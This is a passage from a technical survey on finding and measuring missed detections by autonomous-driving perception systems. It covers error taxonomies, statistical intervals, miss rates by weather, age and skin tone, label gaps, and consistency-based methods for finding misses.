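| Classification and localisation | A box of the wrong class that overlaps her by 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Duplicate | A second good box on a pedestrian already matched |
| Background | A box that overlaps every label by less than 0.1 |
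| Missed | No box that would put her under classification or localisation error |

A plain count of false negatives includes people from the first two rows as well as the last, although they may need different repairs.

TIDE compares the types of error by repairing one type at a time and recalculating average precision (AP). In the earlier example of twelve boxes and ten pedestrians, AP was 0.72 and two pedestrians had no box at any score. TIDE repairs missed objects by removing them from the list of labels, so the sum of precisions is divided by eight instead of ten and AP rises to 0.90. Deleting only the boxes on the signpost, the bush and the shadow raises AP from 0.72 to 0.79, and deleting only the duplicate raises it to 0.73. Missed pedestrians therefore lower this detector's AP the most. Each repair starts from the original output because, as Bolya and colleagues show, repairing errors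 cumulatively exaggerates the effect of whichever type is repaired last.

TIDE uses all the boxes, however low their scores. In the example, it counts pedestrians with scores of 0.37 and 0.15 as found, although a car with a threshold of 0.5 would miss both. An engineer diagnosing the car should therefore delete the boxes below its threshold before running TIDE.

TIDE's error labels also describe the detector's output, not the cause of the error. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) attributes most of TIDE's localisation errors to failures in the part of the detector that assigns classes, so training the network to draw tighter boxes may do little. TIDE deliberately leaves out properties of the scene, as the survey *Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022) notes, so checking whether night-time errors are mostly true misses requires running TIDE separately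 on the night-time data.

### How much a slice can show

Narrow slices contain few objects. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 200 night-time pedestrians. The observed miss rate is 15%, but another 200 pedestrians from the same streets would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed rate (0.15), n is the number of pedestrians (200) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 10.7% to 20.6%. If the developer's target is 12%, these data can't show whether the detector meets it.

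The formula assumes that the 200 detection results are independent. In driving data they rarely are, because one pedestrian may appear in many consecutive frames. If the 200 labels belong to 40 people, each either found in every frame or missed in every frame, the sample is effectively 6 misses in 40, and the interval widens to about 7% to 29%. Counting each encounter with a person once, instead of once per frame, avoids this false precision.

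Testing many slices also makes false findings more likely. Four distance bands, three levels of occlusion, two of light and four kinds of weather make 96 slices. Suppose the detector is equally good on all of them, and an engineer tests each at the usual 5% significance level. About five slices will look different from the rest by chance, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95⁹⁶, or 99%. The team may then spend a month collecting images of, say, half-hidden pedestrians in daytime sleet, even though the detector does no worse on them.

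One remedy is a stricter test, such as dividing the 5% threshold by 96, though this makes real weaknesses harder to detect in small slices. Another is to search for weak slices in half of the recordings and test only those slices in the other half, keeping all recordings of the same street in the same half. The same precautions apply when comparing two versions of a detector.

Very large datasets have the opposite problem. With 100,000 pedestrians in each of two groups, a difference between 14% and 15% is highly significant and may still be too small to matter. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference that doesn't grow with the sample:

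h = 2(arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂).

It is 0.03 for 15% and 14%. They treat an impact of 0.6 or above as high, and hidden legs and ankles reach that level for some detectors.

### Darkness, weather and occlusion

Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors on images from clear days, then tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from a second dataset, ACDC. The table gives YOLO11m's miss rates. The intervals are calculated with the Wilson formula, treating each labelled person as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

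| Condition | People labelled | People missed | 95% interval | Cars missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,242 | 45% | 43–46% | 24% |
| Fog | 238 | 55% | 48–61% | 24% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 58% | 56–60% | 26% |
| Snow | 778 | 53% | 49–56% | 23% |
| Night | 829 | 64% | 60–67% | 40% |

Darkness raised the miss rate most for both cars and people. Fog, rain and snow also raised it for people but barely changed it for cars, so a test that counted only cars would have found almost no effect of weather. The miss rate for trucks at night appears even higher, at 77%, but there were only 22 of them and the interval runs from 57% to 90%.

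The clear images come from one dataset and the others from another, recorded in different places and possibly labelled differently. Some of the difference between rows may therefore not be due to weather. YOLO11m's AP, averaged over classes, was slightly higher in fog than on clear days (0.69 against 0.68), which hints at this because fog is unlikely to improve detection.

Comparisons within one dataset are easier to interpret. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used clear daytime images from BDD100K to set a score threshold at which a detector missed no more than 20% of objects. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Lowering the threshold brought the night rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planner to use. The work is at an early stage, but it shows that a threshold that looks safe in daytime tests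 does not remain so at night, and that lowering it is not a practical fix for this detector.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. The detectors' average miss rate for adults doubled from 19% by day to 38% at night. The increase varied widely, from 5% to 7% for Cascade R-CNN and from 35% to 73% for PRNet, so the average doubling is a poor prediction for any particular detector.

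A detector's confidence scores may give no warning that it is missing more people. Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between a detector's scores and the share of its boxes that are correct. For YOLO11m, it was 0.02 on clear days and 0.01 at night, so by this measure the scores were slightly more trustworthy at night. Over the same change in conditions, the miss rate for people rose from 45% to 64%. Calibration error doesn't reflect these misses because it is calculated only from the boxes the detector outputs, which leaves out any pedestrian without a box.

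Vassilev and colleagues, most of them at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied how these conditions combine. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph and varied the cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects blocking the view, testing 972 combinations in the first round. They ran five detectors on each frame and checked whether the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road.

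In good weather with nothing blocking the sign, they passed easily. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, the average confidence was almost zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. With the same ambulance in the way on a rainy night, detections were unstable. Confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and then reached 0.75 at about 12.5 metres. In combined cloud, rain, fog and darkness, it did not reach 0.75 until between 11 and 12 metres.

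In these examples, occlusion alone caused most of the delay, and bad weather took away another metre or two. But the researchers picked them to illustrate poor performance, so they don't show how often it occurs. Across the whole first round, fog and low sun were the most damaging weather settings. The criterion is also lenient in rain because it uses the stopping distance for a dry road, and a wet road can require twice as much.

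A stop sign is flat, red and stationary, and tests with a real vehicle give the simulation only limited support. The study is therefore evidence that the effects of different conditions compound, but it can't be used to estimate miss rates for pedestrians.

### Reflective clothing in driver-assistance tests

Clothing is hard to study in street images because few people in them wear reflective gear. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, avoided this problem by testing automatic emergency braking on a track, using three ordinary 2023 cars. Automatic emergency braking assists human drivers by braking when they fail to, and none of the cars was self-driving.

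In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), each car drove at 25 mph in the dark towards an adult-sized dummy crossing its path. The researchers varied the dummy's clothes and lit the crosswalk at 10 lux, at the federally recommended 20 lux, or not at all. The table gives the average reduction in speed with low beams.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V, unlit | Honda CR-V, 20 lux | Mazda CX-5, unlit | Mazda CX-5, 20 lux |
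|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped without touching the dummy in every run but one. The Honda hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%.

The most troubling result is that neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the strips, even under lighting in which both slowed for black clothes. The strips follow the pattern on road workers' clothing, which helps human drivers recognise a moving person. IIHS doesn't know why the two cars didn't slow, but the Forester's results show that the failure isn't inherent in automatic braking.

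Speed reduction measures the performance of the whole system, so these figures are not miss rates. A car that doesn't slow may have failed to detect the dummy, or detected it and rejected it as a false alarm. Three car models also can't represent all driver-assistance systems, let alone a robotaxi with LiDAR. Still, the result gives developers of self-driving cars a reason to measure miss rates separately for pedestrians in reflective clothing, though they will probably have to stage the recordings.

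### Children and adults

The largest difference between groups of people was by age, with children missed more often than adults. Li and colleagues had two annotators label pedestrians as adults or children from their appearance. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rate was 43.9% for 591 children and 23.8% for 19,524 adults, so the children's rate was 1.8 times the adults'. Li and colleagues describe the children's rate as "20.14% higher", but 20.14 is the difference in percentage points.

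The ratio was larger for the better detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. At night it missed 7% of adults and 34% of children. Only 71 of the children appear in night images, so the interval for their miss rate is wide, roughly 24% to 45%, but even the lower end is far above the adult rate.

Li and colleagues compared the miss rates for children and adults for each detector on each dataset. The children's rate was significantly higher in 30 of the 32 comparisons, where chance alone would produce one or two significant differences. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite other work with a lower ratio, 1.3 to 1.4, so the size of the gap depends on the detectors and data, but detectors do seem to miss children more often than adults.

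Detectors most likely miss children more often because children appear smaller in the image. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small boxes. But they did not compare children with adults of the same height in the image, so children's proportions or movements may also make them harder to detect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did check for the effect of size when studying body pose, by repeating their analysis on pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall. The cause matters to developers because, if small boxes are the whole problem, training on more examples of distant adults would also improve the detection of children.

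Differences between women and men are much less certain. In two daytime datasets, one of 16 comparisons was significant, which is what chance would produce. In the EuroCity-Night dataset, seven of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men. Across all night images, the gap averaged 3.4 percentage points. These seven results are not independent, because all eight detectors were tested on the same 1,318 women and 1,265 men. If those women happened to stand in darker places, every detector would show the gap. The gap is worth testing on new recordings.

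### Skin tone

The evidence on skin tone is contradictory. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) divided pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter and darker groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification of skin. It found that detectors performed worse on the darker group, and that neither time of day nor occlusion explained the difference.

Li and colleagues tested newer detectors using skin-tone labels for the same dataset and did not reproduce this result. On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of 2,724 light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% of 789 dark-skinned ones. Three of the eight detectors missed a significantly higher share of light-skinned pedestrians, by 2 to 4 percentage points. At night, the average miss rate was 3 points higher for light-skinned pedestrians, but the difference was not significant.

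In contrast, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a DETR detector found lighter-skinned people more often and with higher confidence when tested on FACET, an image collection with skin-tone annotations. Performance fell for every skin tone when the researchers darkened the images. With an equal sample of 1,000 images for each tone, the detector still seemed to perform better on lighter-skinned people, but the results varied more.

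Because these studies used different detectors, images and measures, it is more reasonable to conclude that a skin-tone gap exists for some detectors under some conditions than that skin tone is irrelevant. The direction of the gap can't be assumed, so a developer has to measure it on its own system, with enough darker-skinned pedestrians at night to give a narrow confidence interval. The gap between children and adults is larger and far more consistent.

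### Real objects missing from the labels

All of these rates treat the labels as complete, but annotators also overlook people, especially distant or dark figures. The effect on the miss rate depends on whether the detector found those people.

In the earlier example, the detector missed 30 of 200 labelled pedestrians. If 20 more pedestrians were present without labels and the detector missed 16 of them, the true miss rate would be 46 out of 220, or 21%, and the reported 15% would be too low. If it found all 20, the true rate would be 30 out of 220, or 14%, and the reported rate would be slightly too high. Measured precision would then be affected more than the miss rate, because the evaluation would count 20 correct boxes as false alarms.

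The first case is more worrying and probably more common, since whatever makes a pedestrian hard for an annotator to see often makes her hard for a detector to see too. It also produces neither a label nor a box, so the miss goes unrecorded. When annotators work from the car's own recordings, anyone whom the camera and LiDAR both failed to capture will also be missing from the labels.

Reviewing high-scoring false alarms will uncover some missing labels, but only for people the detector found, so this step alone can make the detector look better without revealing any of its misses. To find the other missing labels, a second annotator has to label a sample of frames without seeing the first annotator's labels or the detector's boxes. If the first annotator marks 180 people, the second marks 170, and 153 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 180 × 170 / 153 = 200. Together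 they marked 197, so about three people are missing from both lists. This estimate assumes that the annotators overlook people independently. It will be too low if they tend to overlook the same people, such as those who are hard to see against a dark background.

### Real objects left out on purpose

Benchmarks also leave out objects that annotators did see. Li and colleagues followed a common convention and counted only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. Khoshkdahan and colleagues set their minimum at 60 pixels. These limits are reasonable because nobody can reliably judge the age of a pedestrian only 20 pixels tall, and a fair comparison of detectors needs labels that people agree on.

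The exclusions usually make the reported miss rate lower than the rate on the road, because small and hidden people are harder to detect. If the detector missed 30 of the 200 pedestrians who passed the filter and 60 of another 100 who didn't, it missed 90 of 300, or 30%, which is twice the reported rate. The 15% is correct for the people it covers, but a reader may take it for the rate on all pedestrians.

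A minimum height in pixels also excludes shorter people at closer distances. In a simple camera, an object's height in the image is its real height times the focal length in pixels, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an adult of 1.7 metres falls below 50 pixels at 68 metres, and a child of 1.2 metres does so at 48 metres. Between those distances, the benchmark includes the adult but not the child. The gap Li and colleagues measured may therefore be smaller than the gap for all children and adults in view.

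Excluding occluded people affects safety most directly. A child stepping out between two parked cars is small and mostly hidden when early detection would help most, but the usual filter leaves a miss at that moment out of the miss rate. A developer can keep the filtered figure for comparison with published results, but should also report the excluded pedestrians as separate slices, with their numbers and intervals.

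## Finding misses by comparing frames and stereo views

Labels cover only a small part of what a fleet records, because a test car may carry several cameras that each take tens of images a second. One way to find misses in the unlabeled images is to look for inconsistent detections. If the detector finds a car in one image but not in a nearly identical one, the car was probably in both and the detector missed it in the second.

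In 2018, Ramanagopal and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a complete search method based on this idea. It compares each image either with earlier frames from the same camera or with the image a second camera took at the same moment.

### Carrying a detection forward in time

A tracker can often follow a patch of an image into the next frame even when the detector no longer detects the object there, because tracking a patch only requires comparing pixels. In each new frame, a matching program pairs the tracker's boxes with the detector's boxes to maximise their overlap and rejects any pair with an IoU below 0.5. Any unmatched tracker box becomes a candidate miss.

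The table shows a hypothetical car in four frames taken a tenth of a second apart. All the boxes have the same height, so only their left and right edges (in pixels) matter. The detector's score threshold is 0.5.

| Frame | Detector's box | Score | Tracker's box | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400–490 | 0.91 | none yet | – | Track starts |
| 2 | 406–496 | 0.68 | 405–495 | 0.98 | Match |
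| 3 | none above 0.5 | 0.31 | 412–502 | – | Candidate miss |
| 4 | 418–508 | 0.84 | 421–511 | 0.94 | Match |

In frame 3, a bridge's shadow falls across the car. The best box for the car scores only 0.31, so the system discards it. The tracker still places the car at 412–502, and no detection overlaps that position, so the comparison correctly flags a miss.

Trackers also make mistakes. If the tracker's box had drifted to 450–540 in frame 4, the two boxes would share 58 pixels of a combined width of 122, an IoU of 0.48. The method would then report a candidate miss on a car the detector had found.

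A tracker also drops an object after enough consecutive missed detections. In an example system from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), this happens after nine misses, and five more lead to a collision with a stopped car. Such a tracker would produce at most nine candidates from the 38-frame miss described earlier, and none if the detector had not found the vehicle before the gap.

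### Shifting a detection between two cameras

The stereo version needs two cameras side by side. An object appears slightly further to the right in the left camera's image than in the right camera's, and the difference, called disparity, shrinks with distance:

d = fB/Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and Z the distance to the object. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.5 metres apart, a car 20 metres away has a disparity of 25 pixels.

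A standard program, semi-global block matching, estimates the disparity of every pixel by comparing the two images. The method then shifts each box the detector found in the right image by the median disparity inside it. If the detector found the invented car at 387–477 in the right image of frame 3, the shifted box lands at 412–502 in the left image. No detection there overlaps it, so it becomes a candidate.

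The stereo cue can reveal a car that the detector has missed in every left image so far, provided the detector found it in the right image.

Stereo comparison also has its own sources of error. A sideways shift of one third of a box's width lowers its IoU to 0.5. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that shift is 30 pixels at 20 metres but only 12 at 50 metres, so disparity errors create false candidates mostly on small, distant objects. A candidate also appears when the detector raises a false alarm only in the right image, or when another vehicle hides a car from the left camera.

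### Sorting real misses from tracker and disparity errors

To remove the false candidates, Ramanagopal and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the answers of many decision trees (30 in this case). It never looks at the image itself. For each candidate it receives eleven numbers:

- the position of the box (two numbers), its width and height, and its confidence;
- how many of the detector's boxes overlap it, with their median overlap and median score;
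- how many other tracks or shifted detections overlap it, with the same two medians.

Temporal candidates have a twelfth number, the length of the track.

The drifted box in frame 4 overlaps one detection, with an IoU of 0.48 and a detection score of 0.84, which suggests a tracker error. The real miss in frame 3 has no overlapping detection. In the experiments, the overlap and confidence of nearby tracks were the most useful features for temporal candidates, followed by position and size. Track length mattered less, perhaps because a tracker can follow the wrong thing for a long time.

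The forest needs labelled examples for training, but it can then search unlabelled logs. Ramanagopal and colleagues got these examples from a game engine, which generates exact labels automatically. They recorded 104 driving sequences containing 80,655 stereo image pairs, at ten pairs a second. They trained the tracker and the forest on 12 sequences and tested them on the other 92. The detectors were trained on separate images from the same game.

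They then applied the whole system, without retraining, to KITTI, a public dataset of real driving recorded in Germany. They used KITTI's labels only to check the system's output.

### What the scores measure

The table gives AP for sorting the candidates. "All flagged" means the system skips the forest and treats every candidate as a miss. If every candidate has the same score, AP is the share of candidates that are real misses.

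| Detector | Cue | KITTI, all flagged | KITTI, forest | Game, all flagged | Game, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Temporal | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| SSD | Stereo | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | Temporal | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stereo | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| RRC | Temporal | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| RRC | Stereo | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

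RRC was the most accurate of the three detectors and SSD the least. Inconsistencies in RRC's output were already a good sign of a miss, so the forest had less to correct. The forest helped much more for SSD on KITTI, where about a third of the temporal candidates were false.

The scores on KITTI are mostly higher than on the game images, which is surprising because the system was trained only on the game. Ramanagopal and colleagues attribute this to small, largely hidden cars, which the game labels include and the KITTI evaluation ignores. The 0.94 is therefore high partly because the evaluation leaves out difficult cases.

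Errors in KITTI's labels may have had the opposite effect. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that the original labels lacked 41.5% of the 5,908 objects in 600 reviewed KITTI images. If the tracking sequences have similar gaps, some candidates counted as wrong were real cars the annotators overlooked.

The AP of 0.94 measures how well the forest sorts the candidates it receives, so it doesn't mean that the method finds 94% of all misses. Suppose a detector misses 1,000 cars and the tracker produces candidates for 250 of them. A forest that sorted those candidates perfectly would have an AP of 1, but the method would still not find the other 750 misses. Ramanagopal and colleagues state that the method can't detect an error on an object the detector never finds.

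Ramanagopal and colleagues also added the boxes from both cues to each detector's output on KITTI and recalculated the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. This gives a rough idea of the share of misses that the cues found. They counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5, because boxes placed by tracking and shifting are less exact than a detector's.

| Detector | F1 before | F1 after | Gain in points |
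|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 69.63% | 73.85% | 4.22 |
| Faster R-CNN | 80.15% | 81.02% | 0.87 |
| RRC | 83.95% | 87.52% | 3.57 |

The gains in this test come from filling gaps in detector output without retraining any detector, so they don't show that retraining on the misses would help.

If precision was 100% before and after, recall equals F1/(2 − F1), which means RRC's recall rose from 72% to 78%. The added boxes would then have recovered about a fifth of the cars RRC had missed. If precision was 90% throughout, they would have recovered about 30%, and more if they lowered precision. By these estimates, the two cues did not find most of the cars RRC had missed, unless precision fell sharply.

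### Candidate counts and error maps

For RRC on KITTI, the temporal cue flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo cue flagged 1,509, with only 493 in common. Together they flagged 2,351, so a developer with stereo cameras gains a lot from using both. The overlap was proportionally smaller on the game images, where the temporal cue flagged 13,205 misses and the stereo cue flagged 8,572, with 2,637 in common.

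The method from the two-annotator example would give 1,335 × 1,509 / 493, or about 4,090 misses in total, but it isn't reliable here. The counts are the forest's predictions and include false alarms, which inflate the estimate. Neither cue can find a car that is never detected, which lowers it.

Candidate counts are also a poor substitute for a miss rate. Ramanagopal and colleagues retrained the three detectors on KITTI and applied them to the Oxford RobotCar dataset, which has no labels for cars. All three found fewer objects there than on KITTI. The method finds gaps by carrying detections forward, so a detector that gets worse can produce fewer candidates, and one that detects nothing produces none.

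For the same reason, the Oxford weather comparison is hard to interpret. The method flagged 6,272 misses by RRC in overcast images and 5,798 in about the same number of sunny images. The 8% difference could come from the weather, the traffic or the share of misses that produced a candidate.

The error maps are more useful because they show which places to examine. Ramanagopal and colleagues divided the Oxford route into small areas and calculated the average number of flagged misses per frame in each. Several junctions had about twice the rate of others that looked similar. On KITTI, they used range data from the recording car's other sensors to place each flagged car in its lane.

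However, a junction may have twice as many flagged misses only because it has twice as many cars. Dividing the count by tracked cars rather than frames would remove most of this effect. An engineer could then search the recordings from the worst junctions for a shared cause, such as low sun along one street or cars arriving at an awkward angle.

### Pedestrians, persistent misses and newer detectors

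The experiments covered only cars. Ramanagopal and colleagues call the extension to other road users trivial, and it would require few changes to the program, but accuracy may well be lower. A pedestrian 0.6 metres wide at 20 metres is 30 pixels wide in the stereo example above, so a disparity error of 10 pixels is enough to create a false candidate, compared with 30 pixels for a car. Pedestrians also walk in groups and cross in front of one another, and Ramanagopal and colleagues say that trackers are weak in crowded scenes with interleaving movement.

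A more basic limitation is that if the self-driving car runs a similar tracker on the road, that tracker has probably already bridged the gaps that the temporal cue finds. The car in frame 3 was then missing from the detector's output but not from the tracks the planner received. Similarly, a system that uses both cameras may still have found a car that the detector missed only in the left image. These misses can still be good training examples, because whatever made the detector fail for one frame may make it fail for longer elsewhere. But they are, on average, less dangerous than the misses that produce no candidate.

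All three detectors date from 2015 to 2017, so the scores don't show how well the method works on a detector from 2025 or 2026. Its premise still seems to hold. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a survey of a widely used family of camera detectors, reports that frame-by-frame detection can still give unstable results when an object is blurred or temporarily hidden. Detectors that combine several frames should have fewer brief gaps, so a larger share of their misses would be long ones, which this method can't find. A developer can check the precision with little effort by reviewing a few hundred random candidates from its own detector, but it needs labels to find what share of misses produce a candidate.

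Other recent work addresses parts of the method. In *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026) propose a statistical test that accumulates evidence of tracker failure over successive frames while keeping false alerts below a chosen rate. They tested it on two trackers and four video benchmarks. The test might remove drifting tracks before they become candidates, though the paper doesn't use it that way. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) also use successive frames, but to predict misses from the detector's internal activity while the car is driving.

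### Hand-written checks on the detector's output

An engineer can also search for inconsistencies with a few lines of code and no trained classifier. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) calls such a check a model assertion. It is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where zero means it found no problem.

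Their "flicker" assertion detects objects that vanish and return. The developer chooses a time window T, and the assertion flags any object that switches between present and absent more than once within that window. The invented car disappears in frame 3 and reappears in frame 4, which is two changes a tenth of a second apart, so the assertion flags it.

A related assertion, "appear", flags objects that are detected only briefly. Its results are harder to interpret because a lone box may be a false alarm, or it may be the only detection of a real car that the detector missed in all the surrounding frames.

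Kang and colleagues tested these assertions with SSD on night-time video from a fixed traffic camera. For each assertion, they checked 50 random flagged examples by hand. The detector's output was wrong in 96% of the flicker examples (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 88% of the appear examples (76% to 94%). Like the AP of 0.94, these figures describe the flagged cases, not the share of all errors that the assertions found.

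The assertions also flagged errors that a search for uncertain detections would miss. People usually choose images for labelling where the detector's scores are near the threshold, but some of the flagged errors were among the top 6% of boxes by confidence. A missing box has no score, so for flicker Kang and colleagues averaged the scores of the boxes before and after the gap. A search by confidence won't find a car that scores 0.95, disappears and scores 0.95 again.

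Flicker checks need closely spaced frames. Kang and colleagues left the flicker assertion out of their nuScenes tests because the dataset's two labelled frames a second were too few. In half a second, a car approaching at 12 metres per second moves 6 metres, and a pedestrian can step out from behind a van and disappear behind another. Engineers should therefore run these checks on the original recording rather than on the frames chosen for labelling.

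The same software can check whether an object's class stays constant, so an engineer could search ordinary logs for the kind of class changes that preceded Uber's crash in Tempe.

### Learning what a plausible track looks like

Assertions are quick to write by hand, but the places they flag are hard to rank. If they flag 5,000 places and the team can review 200, someone must decide whether a half-second gap on a truck matters more than a one-frame gap on a motorcycle. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) replaces hand-set severity scores with statistics from existing labels. Its system, Fixy, learns how common each box volume and speed is for each class, then scores a track by how typical it is.

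The score is the average logarithm of the likelihoods. In one of their examples, a detector finds a truck in two adjacent frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the learned values for these are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = −1.17.

Taking the average keeps long and short tracks comparable. A box that doubled in volume between frames would have a much lower score.

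Fixy's main use is to find objects that human labellers missed. It takes the tracks that the detector found but nobody labelled, and ranks the most plausible first. In one carefully audited 15-second scene, labellers had missed 24 tracks, and 18 of them were among Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates for each class. One was a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second, which an earlier internal audit had also missed.

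In a public dataset from Lyft, 69% of Fixy's top ten candidates were real labelling errors, compared with 32% to 39% for a hand-written consistency check. On the researchers' own data, where the detector had learned from cleaner labels, the gap was smaller, with 76% for Fixy and 49% to 71% for the check.

Like a review of high-scoring false alarms, this search corrects the labels but doesn't reveal the detector's own misses.

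Fixy can also search for detector errors by ranking the least plausible tracks first. In five Lyft scenes, 82% of its top ten were real errors, compared with 42% when the researchers chose detections near the confidence threshold. These were additional to any errors that the flicker, appear and overlap assertions could find, which the researchers had already removed, and some had confidence as high as 95%. However, they were misplaced or misclassified boxes rather than missed objects, so the simpler flicker check is more relevant to finding misses.

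### Rules in temporal logic

Some requirements are awkward to write as short functions because they combine time, identity and position. They can instead be written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences with terms such as "always" or "in the next frame", and a program can then check a recording against them. In 2019, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues applied temporal logic to detectors in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*. USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of them worked, reports that they tested SqueezeDet and YOLO on unlabelled driving video and that the most common violations were missed and misclassified objects, but it gives no counts.

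Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extended the language so that rules can also refer to the overlap and position of boxes. One of their rules requires every new object to remain for the next two frames, if those fall within one second:

□ ∀Id₁@x. ((⊙ ∀Id₃. Id₁ ≠ Id₃) ⇒ □((τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃Id₂. Id₁ = Id₂))

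| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ ∀Id₁@x | In every frame, take each object in turn and remember the current time and frame number as x |
| ⊙ ∀Id₃. Id₁ ≠ Id₃ | If no object in the previous frame had the same identity, so that this one is new |
| □(τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ | then in every frame up to one second and two frames later |
| ∃Id₂. Id₁ = Id₂ | there must be an object with that identity |

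Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested SqueezeDet's output for six KITTI frames against the rule, and the output violated it. The published boxes show why a violation needs checking. In the first frame, a pedestrian with identity 4 spans pixels 861–954. The next frame has no identity 4, which breaks the rule, but it has a pedestrian with identity 3 at 877–972. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.68, so this is almost certainly the same person with a new number.

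The rule also overlooks a box that did disappear. In the first frame, identity 3 belonged to a different pedestrian box, at 522–632, which has no clear match in the second frame. It may have been an extra box on a cyclist in the same place. Because someone else has identity 3 in the second frame, the rule treats the original object as still present. Hekmatnejad and colleagues offer a version that compares the class and overlap of boxes instead of their identities, which avoids this problem but makes the formulas longer.

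A stricter rule describes misses more closely. It allows a high-confidence object to disappear from one frame to the next only if the object was near the edge of the image or another object hid it. The rule therefore flags a pedestrian who disappears from an empty road but not one who walks behind a bus.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the disappearance rule on KITTI's human labels, treating them as a detector's output. They found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and found three such labels. These results are evidence that the rule is fast and finds real inconsistencies, but they don't show how many misses it would find in a detector's output or how many false alarms it would raise.

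Rules can also be too strict. A project summary, *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, gives a rule that a cyclist detected with a confidence above 0.7 must remain a cyclist for the next five frames, or a pedestrian must appear within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. Without the pedestrian option, the rule would count a simple change of class as a disappearance. An engineer looking for the Tempe failure would remove that option, because the change of class was the fault in that case.

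All these rules depend on boxes, which an end-to-end network may not produce. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, apply temporal logic to a network's embeddings instead. They tested the approach on robots handling objects, so its value for driving is still unknown.

In a recording, a rule can also be used to check earlier frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require any car approaching from ahead to have been in the previous frame, further away. One car in a nuScenes scene broke this rule because it had no LiDAR points and no label in the first frame but had both in the next. A detection that starts in the middle of the road, 20 metres ahead, is suspicious for the same reason, since a car can't suddenly appear there. Searching backwards from a first detection can therefore reveal late detections that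 a tracker running forwards can't find, provided the detector found the car at some point.

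## Finding misses with other sensors and stronger models

When a detector misses a pedestrian in every frame and stereo view, comparing its detections across them can't reveal the miss. An engineer needs a second source of detections, called a checker. The engineer runs the detector and checker on the same recording, matches their boxes, and treats every object that only the checker found as a candidate miss.

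The table compares four kinds of checker. Each will also miss some of the objects that the detector missed, and comparing the checker's output with the detector's can't reveal these joint misses.

| Checker | Main cost | Misses it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A detector that uses another sensor | The sensor itself, with accurate alignment and timing | Objects that are hidden from both sensors or too faint for both |
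| An ensemble of detectors on the same sensor | Running several models over every recording | Objects on which all the models fail |
| A large offline model that sees later frames | Heavy computation after the drive | Objects that the sensors never recorded clearly |
| A search of the logs by description | Running a program or a large model on each log for each query | Objects missing from the tracks it searches |

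Checkers also raise false alarms, so some candidate misses are not real. In *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Hu (2020) compares a camera detector with references that could come from other sensors, other vehicles or a stored model of the world. Hu warns that a wrong reference produces a wrong diagnosis.

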